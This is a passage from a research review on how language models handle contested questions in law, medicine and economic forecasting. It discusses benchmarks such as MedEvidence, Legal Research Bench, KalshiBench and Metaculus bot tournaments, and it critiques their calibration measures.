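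A model that understood the question would reach the same conclusion under all nine wordings, but this happened in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. When the wording changed from "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered", the share of scenarios that the larger Llama 3 models judged to be covered shifted by about 45 percentage points. A party to a lawsuit could try different prompts until the model gave a favorable answer.

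Much of the inconsistency probably comes from trouble with negation, so it is little evidence about the meaning of "landscaping". Even people find it hard to say whether they disagree that someone is not covered. Most of the models were small, several had not been trained to follow instructions, and one was GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The prompts also left no room for reasoning. GPT-4, the most capable model in the study, gave the same conclusion for at least eight of the nine wordings in about half the scenarios.

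GPT-4 also came closest to human opinion. With the plainest wording, its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in the share of people who thought the loss was covered. A probability cut-off fitted to the data predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

But its probabilities were more extreme than people's opinions. According to the researchers' fitted line, when GPT-4 put all its probability on "covered", about 80% of people agreed. When it put all its probability on "not covered", about 30% of people thought the policyholder was covered. In one scenario, an artist filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint ruined the walls. The policy covered water damage from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people thought the damage was covered.

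Purushothama and colleagues warn against treating token probabilities as a model's confidence that it is right. Even so, a judge who used those probabilities as a survey of ordinary speakers would overestimate how much the speakers agree.

### When one answer hides a choice

A model could give the same answer under every wording and still mislead the judge. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the debate people would normally have over its meaning.

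They distinguish ambiguous words from vague ones. An ambiguous word has several separate meanings. "Landscaping" might mean making land look attractive, maintaining plants or altering an outdoor space, and a trampoline fits the last meaning best. A vague word, such as "tall", has one meaning with no sharp boundary. A definition can resolve ambiguity, but it often leaves borderline cases undecided.

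Asking a model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" assumes that there is one right answer and that the model can supply it. Most critics, including Purushothama and colleagues, dispute that the model can supply the answer, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues dispute that there is only one. A judge would ordinarily compare the definitions, consider their consequences and give public reasons for choosing one, which the losing side could then challenge on appeal. A model's "yes" also favors one definition, but it looks like a fact about English. On this view, unanimous agreement among models would be even more worrying, because it would hide the fact that other readings were possible.

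This objection applies to more than single words. Rizner, who works for a legal software company, argues that choosing an AI model for legal work amounts to choosing among competing philosophies of contract. Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which models and prompts they use.

One reply is that people resolve ambiguity all the time and models often have to do the same to be useful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this and object only when resolving the ambiguity causes harm, for instance by hiding a value judgement. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often such harm occurs. Newsom described his use of ChatGPT in his opinion, so it was open to criticism in a way that most uses aren't.

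A stronger reply is that models can set out several readings when asked, and the experiments on split decisions support this. In Suttle and Lillis's work, the advocates wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Giving them a summary of the arguments from the real case helped only slightly, which suggests they could find most of the persuasive points themselves.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose building on this ability by rewarding models for pointing out that a question has several readings, and by adding a button to chatbots that shows alternatives. They also describe a system for moderating online content that runs each case through several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to a person if the verdicts differ. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, argue that interface design affects how judges use a model's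 answers.

These proposals would help people who already suspect that a legal question is unsettled. A client who asks "Am I covered?" may not know to ask for another interpretation. A list of arguments for both sides also does not show how many judges accept each one.

### Research agents and conflicting authorities

Lawyers increasingly use research agents, models that can search the web and case-law databases and read the results before answering. This should help with unsettled law, since an agent can look up conflicting decisions instead of relying on memory.

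*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 research questions written by American attorneys. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every criterion the attorneys had set and all its citations checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave fully correct answers to 42.9% of the questions with search tools and only 8.7% without them.

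On 116 of the questions, the agent had to reconcile several authorities, some of them in conflict. Across all the models, 20.4% of answers to these questions were fully correct, compared with 29.9% for the rest. Every model did worse on these 116 questions. The gap can't be due to longer marking schemes, because these questions had slightly fewer criteria on average (9.0 against 9.5).

The category is broader than unsettled law, however, and includes comparisons between states and questions where several bodies of law overlap. Only 27 questions dealt with whether courts agree, and 17.9% of the answers to those were fully correct. In another 25, the agent had to resolve conflicting precedents, and 25.6% of the answers were fully correct, close to the overall average of 27.2%. With so few questions, the true rates could be roughly 10% to 30% for the first kind and 15% to 40% for the second.

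An answer may also have identified the conflict but failed because it missed something else. The models earned between 68% and 86% of the available marks on average, so many failing answers were partly right. Because Drozdov and colleagues didn't measure confidence, their results can't show whether the agents were less confident when authorities conflicted.

### Whether models volunteer that a point is unsettled

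No published test appears to measure how often models tell users, unprompted, that a legal point is unsettled or that courts are split. Legal Research Bench uses only questions with objective answers, and Drozdov and colleagues leave the question of when agents should express uncertainty to future work.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest test. Professionals wrote its 500 legal and 600 financial tasks based on their own work, with 10 to 30 marking criteria for each. One group of criteria covers how well an answer handles uncertainty, and GPT-5 scored highest on it in both fields. But the score combines every criterion in the group, so it doesn't show how often a model mentioned a split between courts.

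*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a grading scheme that would reward such a warning. In one example, someone files a bankruptcy appeal too late. The rules set the deadline, but whether missing it deprives the court of the power to hear the appeal depends on the governing statute and the relevant circuit's decisions. The model answer explains this and advises checking the circuit's position before calling the deadline jurisdictional. Refusing to discuss the law at all would fail one of the scheme's five checks.

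A proper test could ask a model ordinary client questions without hinting that the law is in dispute. Half could concern points on which federal circuit courts disagree, and half could be similar questions with settled answers, so that a model couldn't do well by adding "courts may differ" to every answer. Researchers would also have to date each question, because a warning that courts disagree becomes wrong if the Supreme Court later settles the conflict.

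## Contested medical evidence

Medicine, unlike law, has a standard scale for how unsettled a question is. Systematic reviews, which gather and combine the studies on a medical question, commonly use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Researchers can therefore compare a model's answer with a published expert rating of the evidence.

### How reviewers grade evidence

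Reviewers grade each outcome separately. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the grade if the studies are prone to bias, contradict each other, are too small to give a precise estimate, or cover different patients or treatments from those in the question. They also lower it if they suspect that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished. A high grade means the true effect is probably close to the estimate, and a very low grade means it is probably quite different.

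The certainty grade of a finding doesn't depend on how large the effect is. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results from a systematic review of cholera vaccines by the organization Cochrane. Two doses of one vaccine reduced cases by 37% at one year, with high certainty, and by 64% at two years, with only moderate certainty. The lower grade is probably because the two trials behind the 64% figure disagreed, with reductions of 76% and 45%.

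GRADE's levels have no fixed percentages, so researchers can't put them into a Brier score. They can check whether a model reaches the same conclusion as the reviewers, including when the reviewers found no clear effect. Such a finding can mean three different things:

| Conclusion | What the reviewers found | What a patient can take from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No difference | The studies compared the treatments and found similar results | Cost or side effects can decide the choice |
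| Uncertain effect | The studies measured the outcome, but the results are too weak to interpret | The treatment might help, do nothing or cause harm |
| Insufficient data | No study measured the outcome, or none gave enough data to analyse | Nobody has properly checked |

Suppose a large trial and a small trial each find that infections are equally common with and without a drug, a risk ratio of 1. The large trial's 95% confidence interval might run from 0.95 to 1.05, which rules out any big effect. The small trial's interval might run from 0.4 to 2.5, so the drug could more than halve the risk or more than double it. A model that summarizes both trials as "no difference" is wrong about the small one.

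### Models with the reviewers' own studies

Polzak and colleagues tested whether models can draw these distinctions. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. Each question asks how an outcome with one treatment compares with the same outcome with another. The models received the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion, explained their reasoning and chose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. They saw the full text of 114 of the 329 studies and only the abstracts of the rest.

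Of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers most often, on 62.4% of the questions. GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%, and the difference is well within the margin of error. There were 53 questions that every model got wrong. Reasoning models weren't consistently better than ordinary ones, and extra training on medical material usually lowered accuracy.

The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect". Even the more accurate models rarely chose "uncertain effect", and they often confused it with "no difference".

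One of the 53 questions concerned a school trial that compared daily testing of pupils and staff exposed to Covid-19 with ten days of isolation. DeepSeek V3 answered that infection rates did not differ, citing a rate ratio of 0.96 with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.22. That interval is compatible with a quarter fewer infections with daily testing or about a fifth more. The ratio covered only infections with symptoms, while the question was about all infections. The Cochrane reviewers judged the effect uncertain because the estimate was imprecise and many schools had no test results for staff.

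DeepSeek V3 also made the opposite mistake. Two trials had examined whether surgical drains prevent lymphocysts, collections of fluid that can form after an operation. The model identified their results as conflicting and answered "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had pooled the trials and found no significant difference.

The labels may account for some of the confusion. The prompt listed the five answers without defining them, and the answer key counted "no significant difference" as "no difference". A result can fail to reach statistical significance just because the study is small, so a careful statistician might have disagreed with some of the key. Polzak and colleagues also didn't have a second team of experts answer the questions, so it is hard to tell how far below 100% a competent reviewer with the same abstracts would score.

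### Are the models too trusting of weak studies?

Models matched the reviewers more often when the reviewers had graded the evidence as more certain. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack experts' scepticism towards weak studies. But when the evidence is poor, the right answer is usually "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data", so the lower accuracy there may only reflect the models' difficulty with those two answers.

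Their other main evidence is that DeepSeek V3 matched the review 92% of the time when all the individual studies agreed with it and 41% when none did. However, DeepSeek V3 was also used to decide which studies agreed. The researchers showed it one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the review's. So when the model could reach the review's answer from each study alone, it also reached it from all of them together 92% of the time. For a question with only one study, the two tests are almost identical.

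The 41% is also less worrying than it looks. On those questions, the model reached the right conclusion from the combined studies but not from any single one, as reviewers do when they pool trials that are each too small to show an effect.

Polzak and colleagues then tried a prompt that told the model to act as a Cochrane review author. Before answering, the model had to describe each study's design and patients and assign a level of evidence from a table. Accuracy was still higher when the evidence was more certain. The five weakest models improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's performance dropped by nearly 20%. The table ranked types of study, from reviews of randomized trials down to expert opinion, but included no guidance on when to answer "uncertain effect", so the experiment doesn't rule out that clearer instructions would help.

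In MedEvidence, Polzak and colleagues did not ask the models how confident they were. They use "overconfident" to mean that the models preferred definite answers, not that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy. All 24 models date from 2025 or earlier.

### GPT-5 without the studies

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested what models could answer from memory. GPT-4o turned about 8,500 Cochrane review abstracts into questions with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence". GPT-5 got 67.8% right and GPT-4o mini got 60.3%. The table shows GPT-5's results for each answer.

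| Answer | Questions with this right answer | Share of these that GPT-5 got right | Share right when GPT-5 gave this answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 5,167 | 76% | 84% |
| No | 2,309 | 65% | 58% |
| No evidence | 1,054 | 37% | 30% |

Wang and Chen suggest that GPT-5 gives confident, plausible answers and understates uncertainty. However, their figures imply that it answered "no evidence" about 1,300 times, although that was the correct answer to only 1,054 questions, and that about 70% of these answers were wrong. At least for "no evidence", the problem was that GPT-5 mostly gave the answer to the wrong questions.

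Results from a separate task give their view better support. GPT-5 had to tell whether randomized trials and observational studies had reached different results, and it missed most of the cases where they had. It also chose the right label for the quality of the evidence, out of five options, only 38.8% of the time.

The answer key has flaws. Wang and Chen checked 100 of GPT-4o's questions and found 86 fully consistent with the abstract. The key also uses "no evidence" both when Cochrane found no studies of the question and when it found the studies inconclusive.

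GPT-5 was 79% accurate on the most cited reviews but only 59% accurate on the least cited, and the age of the reviews did not explain the difference. Similarly, in the legal results, models made fewer errors on prominent Supreme Court cases.

Wang and Chen also took 500 questions that GPT-5 had got wrong and asked them again with extra material. GPT-5 got 79% right when given the review's own abstract, and 23% when given up to three other abstracts from a search of PubMed, a database of medical papers. With an irrelevant abstract, it got 10% right, about what asking again would produce, so the search corrected perhaps one error in eight. Looking up sources helps a great deal when a good summary already exists, but much less when the model has to work from related papers.

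Language models can put medical evidence in roughly the right order when asked to rate it on a scale. Wang and Chen had GPT-4o mini rate the evidence behind American Heart Association recommendations from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged just over 4 for recommendations based on several good trials and between 3.6 and 3.8 for those based on limited data or expert opinion. A doctor who saw a rating of 3.7 would be unlikely to guess that a recommendation rested on expert opinion.

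### Evidence grades in a model's activations

A model's internal activations might contain more information about evidence strength than its ratings do. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested this in 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The test used 20,611 short clinical claims, each with one of four evidence grades. Tayebi Arasteh trained a simple classifier to predict each claim's grade from the model's activations at the last token, and also asked the models to state the grade.

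The classifiers had a median AUROC of 0.718 across the 22 models. The models' stated grades were right 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing, and had almost no correlation with the true grades (−0.03, compared with 0.34 for the classifiers). Showing the models eight graded examples hardly helped. Six models gave no usable grades without examples, mostly because they repeated one label or ignored the format, and the comparison excludes them.

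Tayebi Arasteh's own checks count against the idea that the models represent the strength of the evidence internally but don't express it in their answers. A classifier given only the words and letter sequences in each claim, with no language model involved, had an AUROC of 0.789, better than every classifier based on activations. Adding the activations to these text features made the predictions worse. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the most informative activations, which would be strange if they reflected an understanding of medical evidence.

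The signal also failed to carry over to new material. The claims came with grades from three systems: one for preventive care, one for community health programmes and one for the quality of individual trials. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the classifiers on two systems and tested them on the third, AUROC fell to 0.52, no better than chance. Across clinical topics, the median AUROC was 0.58, and values ranged from 0.39 for excessive alcohol use to 1.00 for cardiovascular disease. The highest values occurred in topics whose claims all came from one source, so the classifier could succeed by recognizing the source. In another test, pushing the activations toward a higher grade changed the models' expressed certainty no more than pushing them in a random direction.

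A simpler explanation is that the classifiers learned the different words authors use to describe different kinds of studies. The signal remained after corrections for hedging and sentence length, so it reflected a little more than those two features. On a set of claims in which grade and truth were unrelated, the direction that predicted the grade predicted truth no better than chance, so it wasn't simply measuring truth.

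The reported gap of about 25 percentage points in accuracy between the classifiers and the stated grades is also misleading. Nearly half the test claims were graded "low", so answering "low" every time would have scored 49%, more than the classifiers' 47%. The classifiers had learned how common each grade was from their training data, information the models did not have. The classifiers still do better on AUROC and the correlations, which are fairer measures.

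The grades were an odd target. About 96% came from an automatically compiled database of trials, in which Tayebi Arasteh graded each trial by how its risk of bias compared with that of the others. Neither a model nor, probably, a doctor could determine how a trial ranked from one sentence about its result. About three quarters of the claims graded "high" described practices that later trials had overturned, and their grades reflected the evidence before the reversal. A model with up-to-date information could have lost marks for calling these claims weakly supported.

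The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust the grades these models state, but little reason to think they have better ones that they don't state. The medical exam studies give stronger evidence that models have information they don't express, because token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. A hospital could still use the activations to flag weakly supported claims (median AUROC 0.69), but Tayebi Arasteh notes that an ordinary text classifier does about as well.

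### Documents that contradict each other

Chatbots that search the web often find pages with opposite advice. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) studied how this affects six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen answer. The table gives averages over the six models.

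| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.67 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.81 |
| Correct page, then incorrect page | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.75 |
| Incorrect page, then correct page | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.65 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.48 |

Confidence changed less than accuracy did. Adding the correct page before the incorrect one raised accuracy by 40 percentage points but average confidence by less than 1 point. Adding an incorrect page to a correct one lowered accuracy by 9 or 20 points and confidence by 5 or 6, depending on the order of the pages.

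Reversing the order of two conflicting pages changed 11% to 25% of answers, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate with the correct page first. The difference was 19 percentage points for Phi-4 but only 2 for Qwen3.5-9B, which could be chance. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes with the correct page first and no with it second. It gave each answer a probability of almost 100%, so neither answer hinted that the sources disagreed.

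The researchers also tested whether models could avoid errors by answering only when confident. When models saw only the incorrect page, answering just the most confident quarter of questions lowered accuracy by 2 points on average. The researchers then trained a detector on examples of confident errors, using the text of the question and page as well as the model's confidence. Combining the text with confidence raised accuracy on the selected quarter by 33 points compared with confidence alone. But they trained a separate detector for each arrangement of pages, and the pages a real search tool finds aren't marked as correct or incorrect. A version of the detector that relied on a drop in confidence instead of labelled errors did worse than confidence alone.

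These questions have known answers, so a conflict between two pages differs from a dispute among experts. A model that recognizes the incorrect page should stay confident. The models also had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, so they could not report that the pages conflicted. Larger models that reason before answering may be less affected by the order of the pages, though the judges in Suttle and Lillis's legal experiment included such models, and some still changed their verdicts when the order of the arguments was switched.

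### How much one new fact should count

Doctors also face contested evidence when they have to decide how much a new finding should change a diagnosis. Script concordance tests measure this skill by comparing an examinee's ratings with those of a panel of doctors. In a 2025 study in NEJM AI, McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten models and compared the results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians.

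*Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary of the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, reports 58.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

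The models tended to overreact to new information. McCoy and colleagues describe them as "disproportionately favoring extreme belief shifts", meaning ratings near −2 or +2. Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* quotes the study's finding that reasoning models in particular "underused the 0 response", the rating for information that changes nothing. About 30% of the questions contained an irrelevant detail. Doctors recognized and ignored these details, but the models treated them as significant about 90% of the time, according to *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, an interview with McCoy in the student newspaper The Gateway.

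The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) reports that some recent attempts to improve models' reasoning have made this overconfidence worse. The scores only partly support this. Three reasoning models scored below GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, but the highest-scoring model, o3, is also a reasoning model.

The scoring method may exaggerate the gap between models and doctors. Always answering 0 earned 52% to 53% on the exams that Lubarsky and colleagues examined, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in this study. A model that rarely answers 0 misses those easy marks even if its medical knowledge is good. The study is evidence that models overreact to weak clues, but it doesn't measure their calibration because the models were never asked how sure they were of their ratings.

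*ER-Reason* (2025) applies similar questions to real emergency-room cases, which brings the test closer to practice. Its panel has only three emergency physicians because the work takes a lot of specialists' time. Fournier and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 doctors, and three votes are weak evidence of how emergency doctors as a whole would divide.

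## Economic judgements and forecasts

A person choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage might ask a chatbot whether the central bank should cut interest rates and whether it will. Economists often disagree about what the bank should do, so researchers can compare the first answer only with expert opinion. They can score the second answer, a forecast, against the bank's decision, which will be on record within a year.

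### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

Since 2011, the Clark Center Forum, formerly the IGM Economic Experts Panel, has asked leading academic economists whether they agree with short statements on subjects such as trade, taxes and banking. Each economist picks an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and rates their confidence.

Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared the answers of 15 models with 45,983 of these responses, which covered 885 propositions at an average of 52 per proposition. They told each model to act as an expert academic economist, choose one of the five labels, justify it in a sentence or two and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the economists' most common vote.

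The models' mean confidence was 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. The table shows six of the models, with the ratings converted to percentages.

| | Mean confidence | Matched the most common vote | Overconfidence | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 57.8% | 52.4% | 5 points | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 4 points | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 58.9% | 6 points | 0.101 |
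| Grok 4 | 77.4% | 59.0% | 18 points | 0.187 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.8% | 64.6% | 20 points | 0.206 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8% | 56.8% | 23 points | 0.232 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1% | 45.2% | 39 points | 0.391 |

By this measure, all 15 models were overconfident. Grok 4.1 had the lowest match rate, despite a mean confidence of 8.4 out of 10. The ratings also contained little information about which answers would match. Every model would have had a better Brier score if it had always given its own average match rate as its confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to that baseline, scoring 0.247 against 0.242.

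The models used mild labels, choosing "strongly agree" in 0.1% of answers, while economists chose it in 13.1%. This doesn't contradict a high confidence rating, since someone can be quite sure that a proposition deserves only moderate support. But a reader who sees "agree" will get a different impression from one who sees a confidence rating of "8 out of 10".

Gürdal and Torul suspect that training on human feedback makes models avoid strong labels. To test whether the models' reasons were stronger than their votes, they compared each written justification with five samples, one for each label. On average, this comparison gave "strongly agree" 22% of the weight. But the method is crude. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the tested models, wrote the samples, and labels inferred this way matched the economists' most common vote only 28% to 38% of the time.

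### Problems with matching the majority

Scoring a model by whether it matches the economists' most common vote ignores how the rest of the panel voted. If 45% of economists strongly agree with a proposition, 40% agree and 15% are uncertain, a model that answers "agree" is marked wrong, although 85% of the panel supports the proposition. If 35% agree, 33% are uncertain and 32% disagree, the same answer is marked right, although 65% of the panel chose something else. The models almost never chose "strongly agree", so they were bound to miss nearly every proposition where it was the most common vote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the most common vote 59% of the time but was within one label of it 97% of the time.

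In the table, 13 of the 15 models have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the economists, even though the economists were only 5 points overconfident on average. The scoring standard, agreement with the majority, explains this difference. Economists matched the majority most often when they were moderately confident and less often when they were very confident, because some of the most confident held minority views. A confident dissenter's answer counts as an overconfident mistake even if later evidence supports it. The models' lower ECE therefore doesn't show that they judge their own accuracy better than economists do.

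The models also had no way to decline to answer. About 18% of the economists' responses were "no opinion" or abstentions, and these don't count toward their average confidence. Gürdal and Torul used a single prompt and didn't turn on optional extended reasoning. The prompt gave the models an expert role, which may also have raised their confidence.

As with panels of doctors, a better test would ask the model what percentage of experts chose each label. For the divided proposition, an answer of 35%, 33% and 32% would show the user the split among experts, which a confident "agree" leaves out.

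### Recent and contested propositions

The models did slightly worse on more recent propositions. Their average error, measured in steps on the five-label scale, rose by 0.007 a year, which was significant only at the 10% level. After Gürdal and Torul controlled for the spread of the economists' votes and the share who chose "uncertain", the yearly increase shrank by about 74% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They conclude that models fail on contested questions rather than recent ones. Part of the error on contested questions is arithmetic, because any economist's vote is also less likely to match the most common one when votes are spread out.

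Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 were less confident when economists disagreed more. For each one-step increase in the standard deviation of the economists' votes, which is large on a five-label scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 2.5 points out of 10 and Grok 4.1's by 0.7. On the most contested third of the propositions, some models' confidence ratings helped predict whether their answers matched the majority. Each additional point of confidence was associated with an increase of about 16 percentage points in Grok 4's chance of matching the majority, but the difference was close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

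Asking several models is a poor substitute for asking several economists. Pairs of models chose the same label 69% of the time, compared with 39% for pairs of economists. Even on the most contested propositions, pairs of models agreed 61% of the time, compared with 31% for economists. Models asked about split court decisions also agreed with each other far more often than with the judges.

Gürdal and Torul tested whether models reason about economics or recall published debates by comparing their errors before and after the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. They fitted one line to a model's errors on propositions from the 18 months before the cutoff and another to its errors on those from the 18 months after. If the model relies on recall, its error should jump at the cutoff. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rose by 0.213 steps (p = 0.028), while Claude 3 Haiku's fell by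 0.053, which could easily be chance.

Only these two models were old enough to be tested on several years of propositions published after their cutoffs. The Gemini result is borderline after allowing for two tests, and the later propositions may differ from earlier ones in ways other than being new. The test measured error, not confidence, so it doesn't show whether Gemini's confidence fell on unfamiliar material.

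### Forecasts on a betting exchange

Forecasts avoid the problem of choosing the right experts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. Five models with training data ending by October 1, 2025 answered 300 questions that closed after that date. They received only the question, the rules for settling it, and an instruction to be calibrated. Sports and politics dominate the set. Only 12 questions were about economics or financial markets, and another 41 were about companies or cryptocurrencies.

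Nel reports expected calibration errors from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Since 40% of the questions ended in "yes", a forecaster who always said 40% would have a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude did better, at 0.227. Nel concludes that most models forecast worse than the base rate and that extended reasoning harms calibration.

These results are probably due in large part to models giving a different probability from the one requested. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, yet gave a number above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. It seems to have given its confidence in its own answer, so "no, 95%" was scored as a 95% chance of "yes". The paper's figures for GPT-5.2's most confident answers conflict, as this mix-up would cause them to. By one measure, it was wrong on 28% of the answers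 it gave at over 90% confidence, and by another it was right on only 34% of them. Three other models show the same pattern to a lesser extent, and Claude hardly shows it.

The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is a safer measure because it doesn't depend on which side the number referred to. The gap was about 15 points for GPT-5.2, 16 for Qwen3, and 4 or 5 for Claude, though Claude's could be due to chance. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 69%, while always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time. The models were therefore probably overconfident, but much less so than the reported ECEs suggest.

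*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) shows why probabilities and confidence ratings need separate treatment. Models gave a probability for each result of a football match, as well as a rating of their overall confidence. The probabilities had no consistent bias. The confidence ratings were not calibrated probabilities, but they ranked the forecasts well. The model's most likely result was correct in 73% of the forecasts with the highest confidence and 50% of those with the lowest.

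*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which also compared models with betting markets, was more favourable to the models. Leading models had Brier scores of 0.18 to 0.22, similar to the market's, and were better calibrated than the market. These scores are not directly comparable with KalshiBench's, because good scores are easier to get when most questions in a set resolve the same way.

### Bots against professional forecasters

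The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments between professional forecasters and bots, programs that use language models to make predictions. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. On a question with a fixed list of outcomes, the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}\right)$$

where each *p* is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.0, which means they gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, on a geometric average. Their score rose to −1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 it was −0.26, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, so close that the professionals' lead is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935).

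This score penalizes overconfidence heavily. If the professionals give an event a 20% chance and the bots give it 1%, the bots score −300 on that question when the event happens, enough to cancel an average lead of 3 points over 100 questions. A team that was often badly overconfident could hardly have scored so close to the professionals.

Several differences could explain why these bots did so much better than the models in KalshiBench. Many of them run newer models. They also search for recent news, whereas the KalshiBench models had to forecast from memory. Metaculus's own bots prompt the model for five forecasts on each question and combine them, and the team's forecast then combines ten bots. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.5, while teams of two to ten scored about −2. More extensive reasoning also seemed to help. Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and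 higher reasoning settings, and the higher setting scored better for all eight.

Combining forecasts helps only if the bots are good. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A single forecast from an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to be as accurate as the combined forecast of the top ten bots.

ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that models had probably caught up. However, the benchmark last collected the human forecasts in 2024, and the margins of error overlap. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown.

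### Ranges for prices and statistics

Many financial forecasts are numbers, so the natural way to express uncertainty is a range. If a model gives 90% ranges for 100 company revenues, about 90 of the results should fall inside them. This share is called coverage. A forecaster could get full coverage with absurdly wide ranges, so researchers also use the interval score, which penalizes width as well as misses. For a range from *l* to *u* and an outcome *y*, it is

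$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\; l-y,\; y-u)$$

where *α* is 0.1 for a 90% range, and lower is better. Suppose a model predicts an interest rate between 3.0% and 3.5%, and the rate turns out to be 3.75%. The score is 0.5 + 20 × 0.25, or 5.5. A range from 2.5% to 4.0% would have scored 1.5.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions, 258 of them about business, finance and technology. One question asked for the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. The models could search a collection of older news articles. Coverage, the share of correct answers that fell inside a model's ranges, ran from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the best model missed about twice as often as it should have. The models widened their ranges for harder questions, but not enough. Most had coverage above 80% when the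 answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was over 100,000.

Users rarely specify a confidence level. When Qin and Andriushchenko left it out of the prompt, GPT-5.4's ranges got narrower and its coverage fell from 75% to 68%. A range with no stated level can't strictly be miscalibrated, but a reader may well assume it includes nearly every plausible outcome.

Ranges can be much more reliable when the prompt contains the relevant history. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for unnamed stocks and asked for an 80% range for the next month's return, using 10,000 combinations of stock and month. The table compares their result with those of other studies, two of which asked about existing rather than future quantities.

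| Study | What the models estimated | Requested coverage | Actual coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Next month's return on a stock, from its past returns | 80% | 76.9% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Figures in future news stories | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* | Population statistics, including labour market figures | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Epstein and colleagues | Rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities | 99% | 65% on average |

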